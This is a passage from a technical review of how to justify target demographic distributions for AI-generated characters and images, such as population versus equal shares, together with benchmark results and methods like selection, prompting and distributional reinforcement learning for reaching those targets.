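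Giving every category an equal share also weights individual people very unequally. The US census table that Zheng and colleagues use has eight racial and ethnic categories, so each would get 12.5%. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, who are 0.19% of residents, would appear at 66 times their share of the population, and non-Hispanic White people at about a fifth of theirs. In Egypt, about 95% of people are Muslim and 5% are Christian, but equal shares for the table's seven religious categories would make one in seven characters Hindu.

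Someone who cares about visibility can accept this objection and ask for a minimum share instead. Raising the 2% group to a floor of 5% would reduce the other groups' combined share only from 98% to 95%. Zheng and colleagues point out that a floor is an incomplete target until someone specifies which groups it covers, how high it is and which groups' shares shrink to make room. Splitting a group would also give its members two floors instead of one, so the list of categories still has to be justified, although much less depends on it.

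Corrective targets, which deliberately show some groups more often than they occur, need a similar justification. A simple method is to multiply each group's population share by a weight and rescale the results to total 100%. Raising a group from 10% to 30% then requires a weight of about 3.9 if all the other weights are 1. The general aim of increasing diversity doesn't determine that weight. Minority status doesn't determine it either, since a small group may not be disadvantaged and a large one may face exclusion.

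### When the right answer is uncertain

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, give formal definitions for a related problem, in which software reconstructs a sharp photograph from a blurry one. A program called PULSE had turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a White man. Let *x* be the original photograph, *y* the blurry version and *x*′ the reconstruction. For each group *i*, they define:

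- Representation demographic parity: P(*x*′ is in *i* | *x* is in *i*) is the same for every group.
- Proportional representation: P(*x*′ is in *i*) = P(*x* is in *i*).
- Conditional proportional representation: P(*x*′ is in *i* | *y*) = P(*x* is in *i* | *y*) for every blurry picture *y*.

The first definition requires every group to have the same chance of a correct result, and the second requires each group's overall share of the outputs to be correct. In general, a program can't satisfy both if one group is a majority and the blurry pictures don't always distinguish it from the others.

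Suppose there are 80 dogs and 20 cats, and the program gets 75% of each right. It turns 5 cats into dogs and 20 dogs into cats, so the results show 35 cats instead of 20. To keep the total at 20, it would have to turn as many cats into dogs as dogs into cats. With eight errors each way, for example, it would get 60% of the cats and 90% of the dogs right.

Representation demographic parity also depends on the choice of categories. If the program sometimes confuses South Asian and East Asian people, those errors count when the two are separate groups but not when both count as Asian, so the success rate is higher for the combined group than for the separate groups. The rate for White people can't equal both the combined rate and the separate rates, so a program that ever confuses the two groups can't satisfy the definition under both groupings.

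A program satisfies conditional proportional representation if it picks at random from the possible originals, in proportion to how probable each is given the blurry picture. Jalal and colleagues prove that sampling this way satisfies it for every possible grouping, even if the program doesn't know the groups. A program that always picks the most probable original represents minorities much worse. In one test with 80% dogs, PULSE turned 80% of the cats into dogs but only 2% of the dogs into cats.

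An unspecified prompt can be treated like a blurry photograph of what the user has in mind. If 20% of the people who type "a nurse" are thinking of a man, the model would draw a man 20% of the time, and users who got the wrong picture could try again. This gives the request standard a precise meaning for open prompts. But many users have nobody particular in mind, so their prompts have no original to recover. The approach would also reproduce users' stereotypes, and it requires data on what they intend.

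### Building a target step by step

*Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng et al., August 2026) is the most detailed attempt to justify a target distribution for open prompts such as "a CEO in the United States". It argues that anyone who adopts a target makes four commitments, whether or not they state them.

Evaluators first specify what they are evaluating and for what use. The outputs here are invented characters, counted one per story or description. The model distributes among groups the chance of being shown in a role, not access to the job itself. The declared use is to portray the contemporary public world, which excludes historical reconstruction, writing for a particular audience and simulating a workforce.

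The second commitment is to decide whose representation counts, and why. The prompt suggests two populations, the country's residents and the people who hold the job. The paper treats residents as a relevant population on the premise that the prompt names a social world, and that it matters whether a model's portrayal of that world includes or excludes its members.

Workforce figures aren't a justified reference distribution for the characters a model invents in stories. The figures may be accurate, but they record the outcome of schooling, hiring and discrimination, and accuracy alone doesn't show that invented characters should reproduce that outcome. A story can also depict a chief executive's work correctly whatever the character's gender. Someone who declares a different purpose, such as simulating the workforce, could use the figures as a reference.

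The third commitment is a rule for dividing the outputs. The paper gives every resident equal weight unless someone justifies unequal weights. Each group's target is then its share of the population, whether the outputs depict nurses, engineers or chief executives. The fourth commitment is the choice of data and categories that turn the rule into numbers. If no suitable statistics exist, the auditor should leave the comparison out.

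The second commitment is the most open to dispute. Residence is no more neutral than employment, because borders and migration have their own histories of exclusion, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. They base their choice on the declared use, and they say that the words "in the United States" don't require this interpretation. A reader who takes the stories as information about a profession could reasonably object that women are about 8% of US firefighters, while a model that followed the population would show them about six times as often.

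The equal-weight rule can't cover every attribute either. About a fifth of US residents are children, but a fifth of invented surgeons should not be. Age is relevant to being a surgeon and religion is not, so an auditor who extends the method has to decide for each attribute whether the role should be allowed to affect it.

### How much does the choice change the scores?

In the paper's chief-executive example, women were over-represented by every comparison. They made up 77% to 100% of the characters, compared with 33.0% of chief executives, 49.8% of residents and the 50.0% that equal shares would require. The choice of comparison matters more for other jobs. If a model wrote only about women, its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the population would be 0.31 for any job. Its divergence from the workforce would be only 0.07 for nurses, about 87% of whom are women, but 0.68 for engineers.

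AP-Bench, the paper's benchmark, tests this on a large scale. Six models produced 51,840 stories and character descriptions about six jobs in 12 places, with 30 outputs for each combination of model, job, place, format and type of prompt. Half of the prompts didn't mention demographics. The rest told the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, but not which ones to choose. The main scores use only these prompts, because models seldom mention the last three attributes otherwise. They average the divergence over those three attributes:

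| Model | Distance from population shares | Distance from equal shares | Average change per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

A model's overall score falls by only 0.04 to 0.07 when equal shares replace population shares, because the rises and falls in single comparisons largely cancel. A single comparison, such as the religion of nurses in Brazil, moves by about 0.3 on average. If an auditor accepted distances up to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, the switch would change the pass or fail result for between 12.8% and 40.0% of comparisons, depending on the model and the limit. The outputs don't follow either standard, and every model scored best against a blend that gave equal shares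 a weight of about 60% to 70%.

Sexual orientation had the largest distances from the population, between 0.776 and 0.933. Because the total variation distance is never smaller than the Jensen–Shannon divergence, these scores imply that, on average, at most about 24% of GPT-5.6's characters and 7% of Claude Sonnet 5's could have been heterosexual, compared with 94% to 98% of people in the six places with data. What the models wrote is much closer to equal shares for four categories, which would make 25% of characters heterosexual.

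The instruction to state an orientation may have caused much of this, because writers rarely mention that a character is straight. In a separate experiment with 6,480 outputs, asking for one attribute at a time instead of four also changed the mix. The scores therefore measure what models produce when told to specify these attributes, and the models' ordinary stories may be quite different.

### From a distance to a verdict

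Zheng and colleagues don't conclude that the six models are unfair. That conclusion would need two more premises, one of which is that a mix of characters is unfair to the extent that it differs from the best-justified target. This premise leaves out characters whose attributes the text never states, so a model that mentions religion in every story could get the same score as one that mentions it in one story out of twenty.

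The other premise is that the measured distance is close to the distance that matters. This requires the sample to represent the model's full output distribution, the census to measure the right public, and the chosen target to be close to the one that would be accepted after a full debate. The sample is the smallest concern, because a model that matched the target exactly would score at most about 0.033 by chance. Having the models write more stories would not address the other two concerns.

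Deciding whether a model passes an audit also requires a limit on acceptable error. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* distinguishes target fairness, where an audit measures the distance from an ideal, from threshold fairness, where it also sets the distance at which a model fails. The survey finds that most audits only measure the distance. It also cites a study by Naik and Nushi, in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of the US workforce figures. For rare groups, a lower limit on the representation ratio would work better than a limit in percentage points, since a model that never showed a 2% group would pass a five-point test.

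### What do people want to see?

Richter and colleagues surveyed 719 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants first estimated the real share of men or women in six categories, including chief executives, nurses and thieves, among other questions that disguised the purpose of the study. Each participant then looked at 11 generated pictures of ten people from one category, ranging from no women to ten, and judged which proportion was appropriate.

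On average, people preferred a gender split close to the one they believed to be real. In three of the six categories, the preferred and believed splits didn't differ significantly. The preferred split differed significantly from 50/50 in every category, always in the direction of the believed split. The pattern held for men and women, for admired and disliked categories, and for people with more and less sexist attitudes. Most participants therefore seem to want neither an equal split nor extra visibility for the rarer gender.

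This is good evidence for using real-world frequencies as a default for gender in pictures of groups, at least for American users. But people followed their beliefs about the world, which can be wrong, so a model that used accurate statistics would still surprise some of them. The method also can't test preferences about rare groups, because 2% of a ten-person picture is less than one person. Richter and colleagues add that users' preferences don't determine what is ethically right.

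A model that follows its own learned distribution can also fail its users, because its most typical pictures can be far from what they expect. In *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), participants ranked Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" by how well they matched their own idea of one. The picture that was third most similar to the model's other outputs appeared in 74 participants' rankings, and 55 of them placed it in one of two low rows.

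People may have preferences about how images depict them that can't be expressed as a frequency. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes work with three disability organizations, two in Kenya and one in the United States, to define how their members want to appear. For blind people in Kenya, it matters that images show braille displays accurately. It also matters that they show blind students in education and careers, because many people there doubt that educating blind people is worthwhile.

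Each organization first chose 400 real photographs. One leader per community then rated generated pictures from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a model to predict the ratings. Its scores agreed with the ratings significantly better than standard image metrics did. The value of the ratings depends on how well each leader represents the community. This standard supplements a target for how often each group appears, since a model could show blind people at the right rate but always show them begging.

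Another option is to let each user choose the distribution. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) let users select equal shares, real statistics or their own figures, and don't claim to know which is correct. This makes the choice visible, as OpenAI did when it declined to name a single correct balance. But most people will never open such a menu, so the default still matters. When Nizam and Davis's system finds no statistics, as for "a smiling person", it defaults to equal shares of six skin types. This default also needs a defence, because nearly anyone can smile and the population's skin tones would be an equally natural choice.

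### Targets for particular uses

The purpose of the outputs often rules out some target distributions. In medical teaching, invented patients should reflect the people who have the disease, not the general population. By that standard, GPT-4 included far too few men among the rheumatoid arthritis patients it invented.

But real proportions aren't ideal for every lesson. If a group makes up 2% of patients, a student who reads 50 cases has a 36% chance of never seeing one from that group. A teacher who wants students to recognize the disease in any patient should include more cases from that group and teach the real frequencies separately.

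A simulated survey has to represent the population it describes, so giving every group an equal share would distort its totals. Researchers can still generate extra members of a small group and correct for it afterwards, as ordinary surveys do. In a simulated sample of 1,000, a 2% group has 20 members, and a result of 50% for that group has a margin of error of about 22 points. With 80 more members, the margin falls to about 10 points, and giving each member a fifth of the usual weight restores the group's 2% share. This method requires knowing each simulated person's group, and it reduces only sampling error. If the model misrepresents the group's opinions, generating more members won't correct that.

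For fiction, the target distribution depends on the commission. A story set in present-day Brazil could reasonably draw its characters from Brazil's residents, while a publisher ordering a series for children in one city might prefer characters who resemble the readers. Zheng and colleagues list the intended audience among the groups that a different use could justify as the target. An invented kingdom has no real population to compare against, so a shortfall can only be defined relative to what the author or publisher asked for.

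Even in fiction, different attributes can need different targets. Equal shares might suit the gender of heroes in a series of adventure stories, but they would not suit surnames, because the rarest surname in the country would become as common as Smith. Names in a realistic story should roughly follow their real frequencies. By that standard, the name Elias is far too common, appearing at about 900 times its rate in published novels, and many ordinary names must be too rare.

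## Can a model be made to produce a chosen distribution?

Someone who has chosen a target distribution can try to reach it by rewording the prompt, generating extra outputs and keeping only some, or training the model further. Each attempt also tests whether the model can still produce the rare outputs.

Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, report that an image model could draw kinds of people that never appeared in 1,000 default attempts. They asked the model, HiDream, 1,000 times for a headshot of someone working in medicine, and had a language model sort the pictures into 16 combinations of gender, age and race. Every picture showed a young woman, and only three combinations appeared. Telling the model to pick a combination at random raised the number to five, all of them still women. But when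 the prompts named a combination, all 16 appeared, and 97.4% of the pictures matched the request.

### Listing answers with probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling as a remedy for typicality bias, raters' preference for familiar text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. Software then draws one joke from the list according to those probabilities. The method needs no training and no access to the model's internals.

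Much of its benefit may come from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared requests for a list of answers with and without stated probabilities, and measured coverage, the share of possible answers that appeared. After 100 answers, adding probabilities changed coverage by −6 to +6 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. But coverage doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right.

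Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, explicit distributions to draw from. When asked for a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. For 100 harder distributions, its median total variation distance from the target was 0.589, after subtracting the distance that chance alone would produce. Verbalized sampling reduced this only to 0.518, because the probabilities the model wrote down were about as wrong as its draws. A larger model might write better lists of probabilities, but the larger models in the study were no better at drawing directly.

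Asking a model for its most likely answers also leaves out rare ones. If it lists its five most likely jokes, a joke with a true share of 0.2% will never be on the list, however accurate the five probabilities are.

### Asking for each group by name

When the target distribution is known, software can choose which group each picture should show, and the model only has to draw it. In Nizam and Davis's system, GPT-4o looks up statistics for the prompt, with sources and a confidence score, and rewrites the prompt once for each group. The system then divides a fixed number of pictures among the rewritten prompts in proportion to the target.

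With an equal-share target, the method raised the two darkest of six skin types from under 2% to 30% of the pictures that a version of Stable Diffusion made of ten high-status occupations. Across 30 occupations, the sum of squared errors over light, medium and dark skin fell by 77% on average. The comparison is indirect, because the occupation prompts named racial groups while the test measured skin tone. In a cleaner test, with prompts such as "a person suspected of a crime", the system specified skin types directly, and each type came within about two percentage points of its target.

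Naming a group can also overshoot the intended share. Two earlier methods, EntiGen and ITI-GEN, produced pictures that were farther from equal shares than those made with no intervention. With EntiGen, between 77% and 93% of the pictures showed dark skin, depending on the status of the occupation. Nizam and Davis think this happens because captions mention dark skin more often than light skin, so "dark" has a strong effect on the picture and "light" has little.

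The method adds less than half a second of computing per prompt, but rounding can eliminate small groups. With 50 pictures, a group with a 2% target gets one picture, and a group with a 0.2% target gets none. Choosing the group at random for each picture would avoid this.

Requests work less well for combinations of people. When Jiang and colleagues asked HiDream for three medical workers with a specified mix of genders, ages and races, only 21.9% of the pictures had that mix. Requests also fail when the model can't reliably identify which outputs have the requested attribute. When asked to invent patients living in areas with a given level of social vulnerability, as measured by an official US index of disadvantage, GPT-5.5 chose a postal code in the right quarter of the index only about 35% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

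### Selecting from many outputs

Jiang and colleagues' own method, published in September 2026, doesn't depend on the model following instructions. It works as follows:

1. Draw a list of attributes at random from the target distribution, one for each output to be returned.
2. Query the model repeatedly and label each output.
3. Stop when there are enough outputs to fill every place on the list.
4. Return a random selection of outputs that fills the list.

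The returned attributes follow the target exactly, if the labels are right, and the user doesn't need to know the model's own shares. The price is extra queries. If the model produces an attribute with probability *p*, each instance takes 1/*p* queries on average. At 0.2%, that is 500 queries, and being 95% sure of finding even one instance takes about 1,500. For a batch of 1,000 outputs, the approximate totals are:

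| Target share | Instances needed | Queries | Queries per returned output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 10% | 100 | 50,000 | 50 |
| 50% | 500 | 250,000 | 250 |

In large batches, the number of queries per returned output approaches the largest ratio of target share to model share across the attributes. This is 1 divided by the lowest representation ratio, so a representation ratio of 0.1 means ten queries per returned output. If the model never produces one of the target attributes, the search never ends. Jiang and colleagues prove that no exact method can do appreciably better for large batches without knowing the model's shares.

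A version that stops early and accepts an approximate match needs fewer queries. In a simulation with eight categories, it took about two queries per returned output to bring the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target below 0.05 per output, while an exact match would have taken nearly five. But this tolerance is too loose for small groups, because a batch that leaves out a 2% group and is otherwise perfect has a divergence of −ln 0.98, or about 0.02 per output, and would pass.

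Labelling errors are a bigger problem. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%, and the model produces a trait 0.2% of the time. Only 6% of the outputs the classifier flags will have the trait. Finding each flagged output would take only about 31 queries, but nearly all the places reserved for the trait would go to outputs that lack it. Jiang and colleagues show how to adjust the target for known error rates. Even so, selecting outputs with this classifier alone could not produce a batch in which more than 6% truly had the trait.

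Selection works best when the prompt has already made the rare outputs more common. When prompts named the combination, getting very close to equal shares for all 16 combinations took about three HiDream pictures for each headshot returned. Pictures of groups of three people took about 12 for each one returned. For the invented patients, an exact match took 21 queries per patient when the prompt named the level of vulnerability, but only 1.7 when it named a randomly chosen county instead.

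### Training on combinations of attributes

Further training makes the model itself produce the target, so users don't pay for discarded outputs. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* describes such a method for images. It uses rules *c* that score a picture by its attributes, for example by whether it shows an older woman. The training tries to reduce the largest gap that any such rule reveals:

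gap = max over *c* of |average *c* in the outputs − average *c* in the reference|

At each step, the algorithm generates eight pictures, finds the rule with the largest gap and adjusts the model to shrink that gap. If it corrected only one rule at a time, fixing race could undo its progress on gender, so it also keeps correcting the rules it found in recent steps. A penalty for moving away from the original model's pictures protects the new pictures' quality.

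The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 10,000 steps and compared it with earlier methods on a few occupations, with a reference collection balanced by gender, age and race:

| Method | Gap for gender | Gap for gender, age and race |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.18 | 1.89 |
| Fair Diffusion, set to balance gender | 0.27 | 1.32 |
| ITI-GEN, set to balance all three | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| The new training method | 0.08 | 0.25 |

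Fair Diffusion removed most of the gap for gender but less than a third of the gap for the three attributes together. This supports the criticism that matching single attributes leaves combinations wrong. The new method shows that training can largely correct the combinations, and pictures still matched their prompts about as well as before. The results for race are less certain because the racial labels came from a classifier that was only 77% accurate.

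The approach can't cover every combination of attributes. According to the paper, 27 attributes can define more than 7 billion groups, which is too many to check, so the rules have to be simpler with that many attributes. Small groups may also get little attention because their gaps are small in percentage points.

### Rewarding a language model for the right mix

Standard reinforcement learning scores one answer at a time, but a distribution is a property of many answers. The algorithm GRPO generates a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If every answer in the group receives the same score, based on the group's overall mix, none is above average and the model learns nothing.

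Arabi and colleagues therefore give each answer its own reward:

reward = 2 × (answer's target share − its share among the other answers in the group)

Suppose the target for heads is 10%, and 32 of 64 answers are heads. Each heads answer scores 2 × (0.10 − 31/63) = −0.78 and each tails answer scores 2 × (0.90 − 31/63) = +0.82, so the model shifts towards tails. Training took one to three hours on a single processor. For a coin with a 0.5% target, the probability of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, which is still about eight times the target.

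The size of the reward matters most for rare answers. A simpler reward that indicates only whether an answer is too common or too rare worked as well as the full reward on most distributions. On those with many rare outcomes, however, the median final distance from the target was 0.60 with the simpler reward and 0.10 with the full reward. Ordinary supervised training on the target probabilities fitted the training distributions better than the full reward did, but it cut the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 51% to 28%.

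Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) combine a reward for producing the chosen mix of outputs with a reward for correct answers in *MaD-RL*. They had a 4-billion-parameter model solve mathematics problems in five human languages and write programs in five programming languages. The model originally used English and Python almost every time, so they first trained it on correct examples in all five languages of each kind. Reinforcement learning for correctness alone then concentrated its answers again, in Chinese on one set of mathematics problems, in Spanish on another, and mostly in Python for programs.

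The simplest of the four rewards for the mix is a category's target share minus its share in the group. Another, derived from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the target share divided by the group share, minus 1, which grows much faster as a category becomes rare. All four brought the mathematics answers close to equal shares, but the simplest usually fit the target worst. Accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with training for correctness alone, partly because the model is better in some languages than in others.

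Kulkarni and colleagues describe a separate failure, in which a category that was supposed to be common fell below 2% of the answers in some runs. The algorithm can reward a category only when it appears in a group of answers. With 16 answers per group, a category that makes up 2% of answers is missing from 72% of groups, and one that makes up 0.2% is missing from 97%.

A rare target creates another difficulty, which these experiments couldn't reveal because every target share was 20%, 33% or zero. In a group of 16, a single example is 6.25% of the group. That exceeds a target of 2%, so the reward discourages the example. With only two categories, this reward can never increase the share of one whose target is below 6.25%. Arabi and colleagues use groups of 64 and leave each answer out of its own count, which lowers the cutoff to about 0.8%. Kulkarni and colleagues mention counting categories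 over many prompts at once, which should lower it further.

### Near-copies and errors

A model can produce the right share of a group and still show little variety among its members. Jiang and colleagues ran face recognition software on the headshots they had requested by gender, age and race, comparing pairs that shared all three attributes but were meant to show different people. The software classified 3.7% of the pairs from Flux as the same person, compared with 83.0% from Qwen's image model and 94.7% from HiDream. The prompts and the software were the same for all three, so ordinary recognition errors can't explain the two high figures. HiDream could draw every combination of attributes on request, but the people within each combination had nearly the same face.

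Selection can't correct this, because by design it returns each group's pictures as the model generates them. Prompting may add its own stereotypes. Nizam and Davis didn't test whether a word for skin tone also changes the clothing, setting or expression, and they list this as a limitation.

Adding random details to the prompt can make a model's outputs more varied. When GPT-5.5 had to invent patients from areas with a given level of vulnerability, the five most common cities accounted for 39% of the patients in a typical set of 50. When the prompt named a random county, that share was 16%.

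Training a model towards a target distribution can also make it give invalid answers. In a separate experiment, Kulkarni and colleagues trained the model to spread its answers over five correct options, such as the five oceans. At most 4% of its answers were invalid when new prompts listed the options, compared with 10% to 24% when neither the training prompts nor the new ones listed them.

### New prompts and new tasks

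Arabi and colleagues' training carried over to new prompts, but less well as the prompts became less familiar. They trained one version of the model on standard probability distributions, and another on drawing coloured balls from an urn and on survey questions with stated answer shares:

| Training | Test | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard distributions | The same distributions | 79% |
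| | New parameters | 67% |
| | New types of distribution | 36% |
| Urns and surveys | New prompts | 80–92% |
| | Book preferences, a new task | 61–72% |
| | No stated probabilities | 56–69% |

The last row matters most for ordinary use, because people rarely state probabilities in a prompt. In that test the model had to infer them, for example from a survey respondent's country. But the figures describe whole distributions, so rare answers may have improved less.

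Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model directly on the shares of Americans who gave each answer in opinion surveys. On new questions, the average distance from the human answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13, almost as low as on the training questions. Transfer between topics depended on how closely they were related.

Open-ended answers were much harder. Jo also trained the model on *Family Feud*, a game show in which 100 people answer questions such as what people read besides books. Before training, for about 30% of the questions, none of the model's answers matched any human answer. Training reduced this share only to 20% on new questions, and the model lost some creative ability on other tasks.

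Correcting an image model toward the same distribution on every prompt can be a mistake if the right distribution depends on the prompt. The programmers of ENIAC, an early computer, were women, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew mostly men when asked for an ENIAC programmer. Fair Diffusion produced an almost even split between men and women, which closed only about half of the gap between the model's images and the historical photographs.
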